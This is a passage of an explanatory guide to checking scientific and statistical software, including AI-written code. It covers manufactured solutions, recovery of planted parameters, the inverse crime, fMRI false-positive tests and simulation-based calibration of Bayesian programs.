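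A program with a bug can also show the expected order. *Rigorous Code Verification* points out that the test misses any bug whose error has the same order as the scheme. Suppose the rod program replaces the heating at each grid point with the average of the heating at its two neighbours. Its errors are 4.1%, 1.0% and 0.26%, and p is still 2. The program converges to the right answer, but its errors are five times as large as they should be.

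*Rigorous Code Verification* addresses this problem by calculating from theory how large the error should be on a given grid and comparing that with the actual error. For the rod, the predicted relative error is about π²h²/12, or 0.82% with ten cells. The correct program's error is 0.83%, close to the prediction, while the faulty program's is 4.1%. The calculation takes expertise for more complicated schemes, so most scientists would do better to check whether the errors are small enough for their purpose.

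### How many mistakes the method finds

A 2000 report from Sandia National Labs describes a blind test of the method by two researchers, Salari and Knupp. Salari had already written and verified a program that simulates compressible and incompressible flows as they change over time. Knupp deliberately put mistakes into it. Salari then tested the altered program with manufactured solutions, without knowing what Knupp had done.

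They went through 21 cases. Ten contained a mistake that would affect the accuracy of the solution, and Salari found all ten. One was a placebo with no mistake. The other ten contained less serious mistakes, purely formal ones, or problems outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the output. Salari found several of the less serious mistakes and missed several of the formal ones.

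The researchers expected those misses, because the method can only detect mistakes that change the answer. If a program repeats a calculation unnecessarily, or takes twice as many iterations as it needs, its output still converges at the right order. Someone who only needs correct results can accept such mistakes.

The score of ten out of ten is impressive but comes from a small sample. A method that caught only 74% of such mistakes would still catch all ten about once in 20 tries. The tester was also the program's author and an expert in the method, and knew that most of the versions contained a mistake. A scientist using manufactured solutions for the first time, on a program they have not read, may do worse. Knupp also chose mistakes that a human might make, and an AI's mistakes may be different.

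Manufactured solutions have also uncovered coding mistakes that nobody planted. Roy and colleagues give examples from their tests of two fluid-flow programs, both of which they found to be second-order accurate, as designed.

### Solvers that AI systems write and learn from

*Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) reviews dozens of AI systems for work with differential equations, including several that write solvers and then repair them. One, CodePDE, fixes programs that crash or produce invalid numbers, then improves the most promising ones based on measured performance. Another, AutoNumerics, runs its programs on coarse grids before fine ones and uses the errors and residuals to repair them. A residual measures how far a solution is from satisfying the equation. Residuals are useful feedback, but one calculated with the program's own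 coefficients has the same weakness as a source term derived from the code. For example, it would be close to zero for the rod program with D = 1.01, because that program's solution almost perfectly satisfies the wrong equation it was written to solve.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) collected 71 solvers, covering eight families of equations, as examples for training language models to write such programs. Because a model could learn any mistake in the examples and repeat it in its own code, they audited the collection with self-convergence, manufactured solutions and comparisons with published results. They note that manufactured solutions detect sign errors and faulty difference formulas that self-convergence cannot.

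For Burgers' equation, they used a sliding wave much like the one above. Two first-order solvers had observed orders of 0.99 and 1.00, and three second-order solvers had orders between 1.97 and 1.99. A sixth solver used a method whose error should shrink faster than any fixed power of the spacing, but its error had already levelled off at about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so they could not measure an order. For Darcy flow, in which a fluid seeps through a porous material, the error fell from 1.12 × 10⁻³ with 16 cells per side to 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ with 128, which gives an observed order of 2.00.

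These results are convincing, but the researchers report them for only six of the 18 Burgers solvers and for the one scheme that all eight Darcy solvers share. They report none for the 45 solvers in the other six families. One of those families, simple advection, has an exact solution to check against instead. In the other five, a wrong coefficient could pass the self-convergence check, as D = 1.01 did. The researchers consider the combined evidence adequate for their purposes and say that more thorough checks would be a natural next step.

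Their results also show that running without a crash is weak evidence that a solver is accurate. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, for eight Darcy solvers per test case. All of them ran and returned finite numbers in the right format, but none came within 1% of the reference solution.

An AI system can now write the manufactured solution too, as in Fung's physics paper, and this removes what used to be the main obstacle. Deriving source terms for a large set of equations is tedious, and people easily make mistakes in it. The danger is that the AI derives the source term from its own code, as in the rod example. A scientist can guard against this without reading the program:

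- Write down the equation, with the values of its coefficients, before asking for any code.
- Choose the function after the AI has finished the program, so that the AI cannot tailor the program to it.
- Have computer algebra software derive the source term from the written equation, or a separate AI session that has never seen the code.
- Check the source term by hand at one or two points.

The last check takes a few minutes with a calculator. For the rod, applying the central-difference formula to the values of u = sin(πx) at x = 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 gives −u″ ≈ 7.984 at x = 0.30. The correct source term there is 7.985, and the small difference is discretisation error. A source term derived with D = 1.01 would be 8.065.

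Even a correct formula can lose precision when it is converted to code. Computer algebra software has produced source terms with constants accurate to only about seven digits, in a program that otherwise used 16. The error then stops shrinking on fine grids, which looks like a fault in the solver. The tester can avoid this by asking for every constant in double precision.

### Shocks, switches, random particles and closed programs

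A shock is an almost instantaneous jump in pressure, density or speed, like the one in front of a supersonic aircraft. Schemes that are second-order for smooth flows generally drop to first order at a jump, and many contain special code that acts only there, so a smooth manufactured solution never activates it. Sam, Garcia-Rubio and colleagues (2026) added the viscosity of magnetised plasma to a fusion program in *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations*. They checked the new code against manufactured solutions, exact solutions for shocks and the original published formulas.

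Testing smooth flows and shocks separately assumes that the parts of the program that handle them do not interfere with each other. Judging whether that is reasonable requires knowing how the program works, so someone who has not read the code should add at least one known-answer test that includes both a shock and viscosity.

Switches, such as the hidden parameter limit that Roache mentions, cause a similar problem. AI-written programs may contain many of them, such as one that resets any negative concentration to zero. If the manufactured solution stays between 1 and 2, the test never triggers the reset. If the solution dips below zero, the reset changes the answer and the observed order drops sharply, even though the program is doing what its user would want.

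The tester can choose one function for each side of the switch and keep each function well away from the switching point, but this requires knowing where the switches are. The tester can ask the AI to list every condition in the code and what triggers it, though the list may be incomplete. A program with ten independent on/off options also has 1,024 combinations, so the tester should start with the one the research will use.

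Programs that follow particles with random behavior are even harder to check. *Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions* (Freno, McDoniel and colleagues, 2026) covers programs that simulate plasma as many moving particles. The particles create an electric field, which pushes them, and pairs of particles collide at random.

Random noise in a particle simulation can hide the discretisation error. If the scheme is second-order, halving the grid spacing cuts the discretisation error to a quarter. The noise falls only with the square root of the number of particles, so cutting it to a quarter takes 16 times as many particles. A test that starts with 10,000 particles would need 160,000 on the next grid and 2.56 million on the one after. Collisions are also hard to test this way, because in any one time step most particles do not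 collide, while a few change direction abruptly. A source term is a fixed formula, so it cannot cancel these random jumps.

Freno and colleagues solve these problems by manufacturing the path of every particle. They choose how the particles' positions and velocities should be distributed at each moment, and give each particle random numbers that fix its place in those distributions. If one of these numbers is 0.3, the particle is always at the point with 30% of the distribution below it. As the distribution changes, the particle follows a known path, and source terms in the equations of motion keep it on that path. Earlier researchers had adjusted how many real particles each simulated particle represents, which could make that number negative.

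To test the collisions, they run the random collision routine many times at each step and compare the average result with the expected change in velocity. They can calculate the expected change exactly because they also manufacture the rules for how often and in which directions particles collide. They tested the approach in three dimensions, with and without collisions and with and without deliberate coding errors. So far it covers only elastic collisions between particles of a single type. Someone also has to modify the program to add the source terms and repeat the collisions, so the tester cannot treat it entirely as a black box.

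A closed program may not let the tester change its equations, but many commercial packages accept user-defined source terms, so it helps to check the manual first. If the program doesn't accept them, the tester needs a function that solves the original equation without any source term, and supplies it through the boundary conditions and starting values. Galbraith and Olliver Gooch (2016) presented "non-intrusive" test cases of this kind for measuring the order of accuracy of fluid programs. The programs tested included the commercial packages Fluent and CFD++.

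The tester has to choose such functions carefully. In two dimensions, steady heat flow with no heat source satisfies D(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) = 0, and u = eˣ sin y is an exact solution. The tester can check a program against this solution by setting the temperatures around the edge to the values of u there. But u satisfies the equation for any value of D, so a program that wrongly used D = 1.01 would pass on every grid.

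A problem that changes over time avoids this weakness. If the rod's initial temperature is sin(πx) and its ends are held at zero, its temperature at time t is exactly sin(πx) multiplied by e to the power −Dπ²t. With the correct value, D = 1, the temperature at the middle of the rod is 0.3727 at t = 0.1. If the program uses D = 1.01 instead, its answer approaches 0.3690 as the grid and time step shrink, and the remaining 1% difference reveals the error.

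## Recovering parameters planted in simulated data

Nobody knows the true value behind real data, so a known-answer test of an estimation program needs simulated data. The tester generates the data from a chosen value, called the planted parameter, and checks whether the program recovers it. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) lists checking code among the main uses of such simulations.

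### The procedure

1. Choose true values across the range that the research might plausibly meet.
2. Simulate a dataset from them, with the same size and the same kinds of noise as the real one.
3. Run the full analysis, from cleaning the data to the final estimate, without giving it the true values.
4. Record the estimate, its reported standard error and its 95% interval.
5. Repeat with new random numbers, typically hundreds of times for each set of true values.

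The bias is the average estimate minus the planted value. The spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, and the program's reported standard error should match it. The coverage is the share of intervals that contain the planted value, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

Suppose an AI writes a script to estimate g from 25 drops of 10 metres, each timed with a typical error of 0.1 seconds. The script calculates 2h/t² for each drop and averages the results. The tester simulates the 25 drops 200 times with a planted value of g = 9.81 and runs the script on each simulated data set. The estimates average about 9.96, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The standard error of that average is 0.29/√200, or about 0.02, so the bias of 0.15 is about seven standard errors, which is too large to be chance.

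Every formula in the script is correct, so someone reading the code could easily miss the bias. The true fall time is 1.43 seconds. A reading 0.1 seconds too short raises the estimate of g by 1.53, while one 0.1 seconds too long lowers it by only 1.24. Averaging the times first and calculating g once cuts the bias to about 0.006.

Planting only the value 9.81 is a poor test, because the script might contain it as a constant. The tester should also plant values such as 8.3 and 11.7. Zero and one can also hide mistakes. For example, Stata's function for drawing normal random numbers expects a standard deviation where the usual notation gives a variance, and Morris and colleagues have seen this confuse several good programmers. A test with a standard deviation of 1 can't reveal this mistake, because the variance is also 1.

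The test should include the cleaning steps because they can change the answer. For example, discarding all readings more than two standard deviations from the average makes normally distributed data look 12% less scattered than they are. A program that then calculates the standard error from the remaining readings will understate it.

### How many repeats to run

The measured coverage is itself uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of random datasets. If the true coverage is p and the tester runs R repeats, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/R). For a true coverage of 95%, this gives:

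| Repeats | Standard error of the coverage |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 percentage points |
| 200 | 1.5 |
| 1,900 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 |

*A Bayesian likely responder approach for the analysis of randomized controlled trials* (2025) uses 200 repeats for this purpose and reports the same figure of about 1.5 points. With the earlier limit of four standard errors, 200 repeats would flag a coverage below about 89%, which is enough to detect large faults but not small ones. The biased script for g has a coverage of roughly 92% and would usually pass, so the tester needs to check the bias separately.

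Researchers often ignore this uncertainty. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 simulation studies published in a statistics journal in 2015, and 93 did not mention it.

The tester should fix the number of repeats beforehand and keep every one. If the program crashes on some datasets, those are probably the difficult ones, and leaving them out can make the program look better than it is. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) follows this rule strictly. The researchers set the numbers of repeats after a pilot run and never replaced a dataset, even one in which no patient had the outcome they were trying to predict.

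The AI can ruin the test by putting a fixed random seed inside the function that simulates the data, which makes all 200 datasets identical. The tester can notice this without reading the code, because the estimates will be identical too.

Plotting the estimates also helps. Morris and colleagues describe a procedure for analysing clinical trials that was unbiased even though almost none of its estimates were close to the true value. The estimates formed two clumps, one above the true value and one below, which averaged out to it.

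### Coding error or uninformative data

A program can fail to recover a parameter because the code has a mistake or the data contain too little information about that parameter. Wilson and Collins (2019) advise psychologists, who often fit models of how people learn, on this problem in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. In their experience, a coding error is "fairly likely".

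Wilson and Collins use the example of a person who chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The model has a learning rate, which sets how far each result shifts the person's expectations, and a consistency parameter β, which sets how reliably the person picks the machine that seems better. They simulated 1,000 choices, fitted the model to them, and repeated this 1,000 times with new parameter values. The program recovered both parameters fairly well when β was between 1 and 10, and less well outside that range. A person with a very high β almost always picks the machine that seems better, so raising β further hardly changes the choices.

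Such a failure matters only if real people have values in that range. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend planting values like those obtained from the real data or from earlier studies. For a completely new model, they recommend as wide a range as possible.

They also recommend plotting the recovered values against the planted ones, as well as calculating the correlation. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports high correlations for a seven-parameter model tested on 200 simulated people. This is good evidence that the data are enough to tell people apart, but as with bayesm, a high correlation does not show that the recovered values are right.

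Simulating far more data often separates the two causes, because it reduces the spread but usually not the effect of a coding error. With 2,500 drops instead of 25, the estimates of g would have a spread of only 0.03 but would still average 9.96.

More data of the same kind doesn't help if two parameters can compensate for each other exactly. A star four times as luminous as another and twice as far away looks equally bright, so no number of brightness measurements can determine both its luminosity and its distance. Wilson and Collins suggest looking for correlations between the recovered parameters. If the planted values were uncorrelated but the recovered ones are correlated, the parameters are probably compensating for each other. The scientist then needs a different kind of measurement, or has to estimate a combination of the parameters that the data can determine.

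Many programs search for the parameters with the highest log-likelihood, a score for how well given values explain the data. The tester can ask the AI to make the program print this score for both the planted values and the fitted ones:

| Score of the planted values | Likely cause of poor recovery |
|---|---|
| Higher than that of the fitted values | The search stopped before it found the best fit |
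| Almost the same, although the values are far apart | The data cannot determine the parameters |
| Much lower | The simulator and the analysis use different formulas |

In the first case, Wilson and Collins recommend restarting the search from several random points and keeping the best result. In the last case, if the model has two parameters and plenty of data, and the simulator and the analysis agree, the log-likelihood of the fitted values will exceed that of the planted ones by more than 10 in only about one in 22,000 datasets. A larger gap therefore almost certainly means a coding error, though the error could be in the simulator.

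### Measurements that come in groups

Suppose a scientist wants to estimate the average test score in a district and tests 10 pupils in each of 20 schools. The scores have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. The correlation between the scores of pupils at the same school is 0.2, so differences between schools account for 20 of that 100, and differences between pupils within schools for the other 80.

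To simulate this, the tester plants an average of 50 and gives each school a random offset with a standard deviation of √20 (about 4.5). Each pupil then gets a further random offset with a standard deviation of √80 (about 8.9).

Now suppose the AI-written analysis treats all 200 scores as independent. Its estimates average 50, so it has no bias. It reports a standard error of about 10/√200 = 0.71. But the school offsets average out over only 20 schools, so the true standard error is

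√(20/20 + 80/200) = 1.18

The reported value is too small by a factor of 1.67. In general, with m measurements per group and a correlation of ρ within groups, the factor is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The program's 95% interval extends 1.39 points either side of the estimate, which is only 1.17 true standard errors, so it contains the planted value about 76% of the time. With 200 repeats, the measured coverage would be far below the limit of 89%, so the test would detect the mistake. With 20 repeats, the test would detect it only about half the time.

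A simple remedy is to average the scores in each school and analyse the 20 averages. With so few averages, the interval should extend 2.09 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. If the AI used 1.96, the coverage would be about 93.5% instead of 95%, an error most scientists could accept. Even 1,900 repeats would usually be too few to detect it, but 10,000 would almost always be enough.

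### The inverse crime

The test only works if the simulator includes the schools. If it draws all 200 scores independently, the faulty analysis passes:

| | Simulator with schools | Simulator without schools |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 50 | 50 |
| Actual spread of the estimates | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Reported standard error | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Coverage | 76% | 95% |

This trap is well known in the study of inverse problems, which involve working back from measurements to their causes, such as from echoes to the shape of a hidden object. The mathematicians Colton and Kress called it the "inverse crime" and wanted the program that creates the data to have "no connection" to the one that analyses them. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, defines the crime as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to create and analyse the data. Wirgin questions whether tests that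 do this are always trivial and whether researchers should always avoid them.

*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* covers a technique for mapping the electrical conductivity inside a body from measurements on its surface. It recommends testing a program first on noiseless data simulated with the program's own model, because a program that fails this easy test probably has a fault. The next test should use data from an independent model of the physics, or at least from a much finer grid that is not a subdivision of the program's own.

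A different grid or numerical scheme makes the test harder, but it does not change the equation. In one set of tests, *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a method for inverse problems such as seismic imaging on data from an eighth-order scheme and tests it on data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes. The simulated measurements differed by up to 10%, so this is a meaningful check of how the method handles numerical differences. But if the equation left out an important physical effect, the data from every scheme would leave it out too.

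The grouped scores need a simulator that reproduces how the data arose, including the features that the analysis ignores. Before asking for code, the scientist can write down which measurements share a school, a laboratory, an instrument or a day, why values go missing and how the instrument rounds them. As with source terms, it matters who writes the simulator, because an AI that works from its own code will probably repeat the same assumptions.

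Wilson and Collins call successful parameter recovery a best-case scenario, because the real process behind the data is likely to be much more complex than any model of it.

### Planting signals in real data

The tester can add an artificial signal to real data instead of simulating everything. The noise then has all its real complications, including those the tester doesn't know about.

Astronomers plant artificial signals in real data to test their searches for planets that pass in front of their stars. A planet the size of Earth blocks about 0.0084% of the light of a star like the Sun. The tester starts with the recorded brightness of a real star, which includes the effects of starspots, instrument faults and gaps in the record. The tester then reduces the brightness by that fraction for a few hours at regular intervals and runs the full search.

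Planting a planet's dip in the data of a star whose brightness varies can expose a fault that a test on a simulated star of constant brightness would miss. Search programs usually smooth out slow changes in a star's brightness, and the smoothing can also remove part of the dip. If the planted dip is 0.0084% deep and the program reports 0.0067%, it has lost a fifth of the signal. The planet will seem about 11% too small, because the depth of the dip is proportional to the square of the planet's radius.

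Repeating the test also shows what fraction of planets the search misses. If it finds 700 of 1,000 planted planets, then detecting 35 real planets suggests the data contain signals from about 50, provided the planted planets resemble the real ones.

Physicists test searches for gravitational waves in a similar way. They can add an artificial signal to the recorded data, or they can move the detector's mirrors to imitate a wave. Moving the mirrors tests the instrument as well as the software.

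In biology, the planted signal can be a physical substance, called a spike-in. Before measuring the RNA in two samples, a laboratory might add an artificial RNA to both, with twice as much in the first. The analysis should then give a ratio of 2 for that RNA. If it doesn't, the fault could be in the code or in the laboratory work. Planting the signal in the data file, as HelixForge does with mutations, tests only the software.

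Where the signals are planted matters, as a recent case suggests. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter had used AI extensively to write a new version of a program that finds cosmic voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies. It was ten times faster than the old version and could handle surveys a hundred times larger. In February 2026, about ten minutes into Sutter's talk presenting it to collaborators, one of them said that something seemed off. The program was handling the edges of the surveys wrongly, and this affected every later result.

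Sutter told the story in the magazine *Nautilus* that August. Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, quotes Sutter as saying that the error, which was not a typo or a factor of two, "was subtle, but it was very wrong".

Planting voids near the edges could have exposed the mistake, but this is an inference and depends on exactly what the program did there. The tester would take a catalogue of galaxies, delete those inside spheres of known size and position, and check whether the program found the spheres. Some spheres would lie well inside the survey, and others would touch or cross its boundary.

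The tester should also report the results for the edges separately. Suppose a survey is a cube 1,000 units wide, and the tester plants voids with a radius of 30 units at random positions. Only about 17% of them will touch or cross an edge. If the program finds 95% of the inner voids but only half of those at the edges, it finds 87% overall, which could be mistaken for ordinary imperfection.

### Real data with nothing to find

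The planted effect can also be zero. Suppose ten of the 20 schools used a new teaching method. The tester randomly reassigns the method to ten schools many times, so that any real effect cancels out on average. A correct program should then report a significant effect in about 5% of the reassignments, while one that ignores how students are grouped by school will do so in about 24%. The tester can also add 5 points to every score in the ten chosen schools, and the estimates should then average 5.

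The tester has to reassign whole schools. Shuffling individual pupils would repeat the inverse crime with real data, because it would break up the groups and let the faulty program pass with a false-positive rate of about 5%.

The best-known test of this kind concerns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested SPM, FSL and AFNI, three widely used packages for analysing fMRI scans, on scans of healthy people at rest. An earlier version of their study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, explains the design in detail.

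The researchers analysed the data as if the volunteers had been performing a task, such as alternating 10 seconds of activity with 10 seconds of rest. They drew two groups at random and used each package to look for differences in brain activity between them. Since all the volunteers were healthy and none had performed the task, any significant difference was a false positive. They also tested whether a single group showed activity linked to the imaginary task. They ran 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings, about 3 million in total.

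In 1,000 analyses, a correct method should give a false positive in 3.65% to 6.35% of them, allowing for chance. The packages did well when they tested each voxel, a small cube of the image, separately. They did much worse in a more sensitive test, which marks every voxel that passes an initial threshold and then looks for clusters of marked voxels too large to be due to chance. With an initial threshold of p = 0.01, error rates could reach 50% or more, according to Nichols's *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016). A stricter threshold of p = 0.001 gave much lower error rates, though they were still almost always above 5%.

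The test also uncovered a coding error that had been in AFNI for 15 years. According to an explanation on Stanford's reproducibility site, the program underestimated how often large clusters appear by chance, so its p-values were too low. AFNI's developers had fixed the error by May 2015. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collects headlines suggesting that a software bug could invalidate 15 years of brain research.

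The bug was not the main problem. When AFNI's maintainers repeated some of the simulations with and without it, they found that it typically added no more than 3 to 5 percentage points to the false positive rate at the looser threshold, and 1 to 2 at the stricter one (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*). They also object to the study's emphasis on its highest figure, 70%, which did not come from AFNI. By their reading, most error rates were between 20% and 40% at the looser threshold and between 5% and 15% at the stricter one. At least at the looser threshold, those rates are still far too high for a test that should be wrong 5% of the time.

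*Cluster failure* attributes most of the inflation to a wrong assumption about noise. The packages modelled the similarity between voxels as fading with distance along a Gaussian curve, but in real scans it extends much further. Large clusters therefore appear by chance more often than this model predicts. Eklund and colleagues note that earlier researchers had mostly checked the methods on simulated data. A simulator built on the same Gaussian assumption would probably have shown error rates close to 5%.

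The researchers' paper implied that this called some 40,000 studies into question, an overstatement they later corrected. Nichols estimated that roughly 3,500 papers had used the looser threshold. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) put the figure at no less than 10% of 23,000 studies. Strong effects in those papers may well survive a better analysis.

Real data can also contain an effect when the tester believes there is none. Eklund and colleagues used a permutation test, which rearranges the data to work out what chance can produce. When they compared two random groups, it gave the expected false positive rate of 5%. When they tested a single group for activity, it sometimes gave too many false positives, especially with scans from Oulu in Finland. They traced this to artefacts that were similar across volunteers, probably from processes such as breathing and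 heartbeat. Removing the artefacts and testing for both increases and decreases in activity brought the rate down to 5%, although for Oulu they first had to retrain the cleaning software on scans from that site. Comparing two random groups avoids most of this problem because both groups contain the same kinds of artefact.

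## Simulation-based calibration for Bayesian programs

A Bayesian program returns a probability distribution for each parameter instead of one estimate with an interval. Planted parameters can test it too, but the tester has to choose them differently.

Suppose a laboratory balance reads θ grams too high, and a scientist wants to estimate θ. The prior describes what the scientist believes about θ before measuring. Here it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so θ is probably between −2 and 2. The scientist then weighs a 100-gram reference weight once and gets a reading y grams above 100. The likelihood is the probability of that reading for each possible θ. If y is normally distributed around θ with a standard deviation of 1 gram, the likelihood is also a normal curve. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives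 the posterior, the distribution of θ after seeing the data.

Multiplying two normal curves means adding their exponents:

−θ²/2 − (y − θ)²/2 = −(θ − y/2)² − y²/4

The last term does not depend on θ, so the posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2 (standard deviation 0.71). If the reading is 1.5 grams too high, the best estimate of the offset is 0.75 grams.

Few useful models have a posterior as simple as this. Most programs return random draws from the posterior, usually generated by Markov chain Monte Carlo. In a language such as Stan, the user writes the prior and the likelihood, and a built-in sampler produces the draws. An AI that writes such a program can get the prior or the likelihood wrong. If it also writes the sampler, it can get that wrong too.

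### Why one planted value is not enough

For the balance, a correct program's 95% interval extends 1.39 grams either side of y/2. How often it contains the true offset depends on what that offset is:

| True offset | Intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 0 g | 99.4% |
| 1 g | 96.2% |
| 2 g | 78.0% |

A tester who simulated data with an offset of 2 grams and expected 95% coverage would reject a correct program, because the prior pulls every estimate halfway towards zero. This helps when the offset is small but hurts when it is large. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes more generally that Bayesian inference is calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single parameter value.

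Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, make the same argument with the same model. They set the true value to 0, suppose that y is 2.1, and conclude that a correct program would seem to have missed the truth. But they give the posterior a standard deviation of 0.5 when it should be 0.71. With the correct standard deviation, the 95% interval runs from −0.34 to 2.44 and contains 0, so the example fails, though their general argument still holds.

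An AI could make this mistake by passing the variance, 0.5, to a function that expects a standard deviation. The program's 95% intervals would then extend only 0.98 grams on either side of y/2, and would miss the true offset 16.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### The procedure, and why the ranks must be uniform

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) draws a new planted value from the prior for every simulated dataset:

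1. Draw a value of the parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from it, with the same size as the real one.
3. Run the program on the dataset to get, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the planted value. This is its rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

For example, the tester might draw an offset of 0.8 grams and simulate a reading of 1.5. The correct posterior has mean 0.75, so about 52 of the 99 draws should be below 0.8. One rank is very little evidence of whether the program is correct, but over many repeats a correct program must produce every rank equally often.

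To see why, suppose the tester simulates a million readings and keeps only those close to 1.5. The planted offsets that produced them average 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The distribution of these offsets is the posterior for y = 1.5, which describes how probable each offset is given that reading. The same holds for any reading, so the planted value is always a random draw from the correct posterior. If the program is correct, its 99 draws come from the same distribution, so the planted value has a 1 in 100 chance of taking each rank from smallest to largest.

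Talts and colleagues prove this with an integral. Let p be the share of the posterior that lies below the planted value. The number of draws below it, out of L, then follows a binomial distribution. Since the planted value comes from the posterior, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and averaging over p gives every rank r the same probability:

∫₀¹ [L!/(r!(L − r)!)] pʳ(1 − p)ᴸ⁻ʳ dp = 1/(L + 1)

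The proof doesn't depend on the particular model, so the tester doesn't need a formula for the posterior. If the parameter can only be a whole number, some draws may equal the planted value, and the tester then has to choose the planted value's rank at random from the tied positions.

The idea goes back to *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (Cook, Gelman and Rubin, 2006), which took the share of the posterior below the planted value and converted it to a position on the normal curve. The blog post *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018) explains that this only works if the program calculates the share exactly. When the program estimates it from 99 draws, the result is 0 or 1 in 2% of fits, and the corresponding position on the normal curve is infinite. Talts and colleagues tried the older method on a linear regression in Stan, which is known to be extremely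 accurate for this model, and the method wrongly indicated serious problems. These false signs of error disappeared when they used ranks instead.

### Reading the histogram

The shape of the histogram shows what is wrong with the posterior. For the balance, the share of ranks in different parts of the histogram would be:

| Program | Lowest tenth | Average of the two middle tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
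|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation of 0.5 (too narrow) | 18.2% | 7.1% | 18.2% | ∪ |
| Standard deviation of 1 (too wide) | 3.5% | 14.0% | 3.5% | ∩ |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | 28.3% | 7.8% | 2.3% | Slopes down |

If the posterior is too narrow, the planted value often falls below or above most of the draws, so the ranks pile up at both ends. If the posterior mean is too high, most draws are above the planted value, so its rank is low.

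A non-uniform histogram can mean that the simulator and the program contain different models, or that the sampler fails on a correct model, but it does not show which. Talts and colleagues found a sampler failure with a well-known model of eight schools. When the model is written in the usual way, Stan's sampler has trouble reaching the part of the posterior where the schools hardly differ, and its draws were biased. Rewriting the model in a mathematically equivalent form removed the bias. They also tested ADVI, a fast approximate method in Stan, and found that it badly underestimated the slope in an ordinary linear regression.

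### How many fits

Talts and colleagues recommend grouping the ranks so that each histogram bar contains about 20 on average, which means ten bars for 200 fits. If the program is correct, each bar will usually contain between about 10 and 32 ranks. The program with the standard deviation of 0.5 would have about 36 in each outer bar, so it would usually stand out. Its coverage of 83.4% would also be well below 89%, the minimum the earlier rule allows with 200 repeats.

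Smaller errors take more fits to detect. If the program reported a standard deviation of 0.65, which is 8% too small, the outer bars would average 24 ranks and look normal. With 10,000 fits, they would average about 1,190 instead of 1,000, far more than chance would explain. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 fits in three of their four experiments and 1,000 in the fourth, which used a complex model of HIV in Kenya. In that experiment, the histogram looked fine, but a cumulative plot, which shows the share of ranks at or below each value, revealed a slight bias in the approximate method they were testing.

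The fits are independent, so they can run in parallel. If one fit takes ten minutes, 200 take about 33 hours on one processor and about two hours on 16. A few fits are enough to reveal gross faults.

### Why correlated draws must be thinned

The proof assumes that the draws are independent, but in Markov chain Monte Carlo each draw starts from the previous one and tends to stay close to it. If a chain never moved, it would return 99 copies of one value. The planted value would then be above or below all of them, so every rank would be 0 or 99. Milder correlation produces smaller spikes at the two ends of the rank histogram, which look like the spikes from a posterior that is too narrow.

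The remedy is thinning, which means keeping only some of the draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

N_eff = N/(1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring draws, ρ₂ that between draws two steps apart, and so on. If ρ₁ is 0.9 and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.9, the terms in the inner bracket add up to 9 and the denominator is 19. The tester should then run the chain for about 1,900 steps and keep every 19th draw. Neighbouring draws in the thinned chain still have a correlation of about 0.14, but Talts and colleagues found that thinning by this rule was enough in practice. If the spikes persist after thinning, the sampler is probably not exploring the whole posterior.

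### Building a model in small steps

*Simulation-based calibration checking in model development workflow* (Modrák, 2022) shows how to use the method while still writing a program. The notebook, updated in April 2026, accompanies a book on Bayesian workflow. Its example is a survey of two subspecies of an animal that leave different average numbers of droppings. The program has to estimate both averages and how common each subspecies is, from counts at 50 places.

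The first version ran, but it wrongly assumed that all 50 counts came from the same subspecies. One simulated dataset was enough to reveal a problem, because Stan's diagnostics gave warnings. One diagnostic, R-hat, was 1.21. It compares several chains that start from different points and is close to 1 if they agree.

After Modrák corrected this, all three estimates for the same dataset were within one posterior standard deviation of the planted values. But R-hat was 2.1, which revealed a problem that comparing estimates with planted values would have missed. Swapping the names of the two subspecies gives an equally good fit, and different chains had settled on different assignments of the names. Requiring the second average to be larger than the first solved this.

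Two of the next ten fits gave warnings because the simulator had drawn nearly identical averages for the two subspecies, so the data hardly distinguished them. Modrák left both fits out. A tester should normally keep every repeat, but the ranks stay uniform as long as the decision to drop a fit depends only on the data and not on the planted values. The test then covers only datasets that produce no warnings, which is acceptable if the scientist would not trust a fit with warnings.

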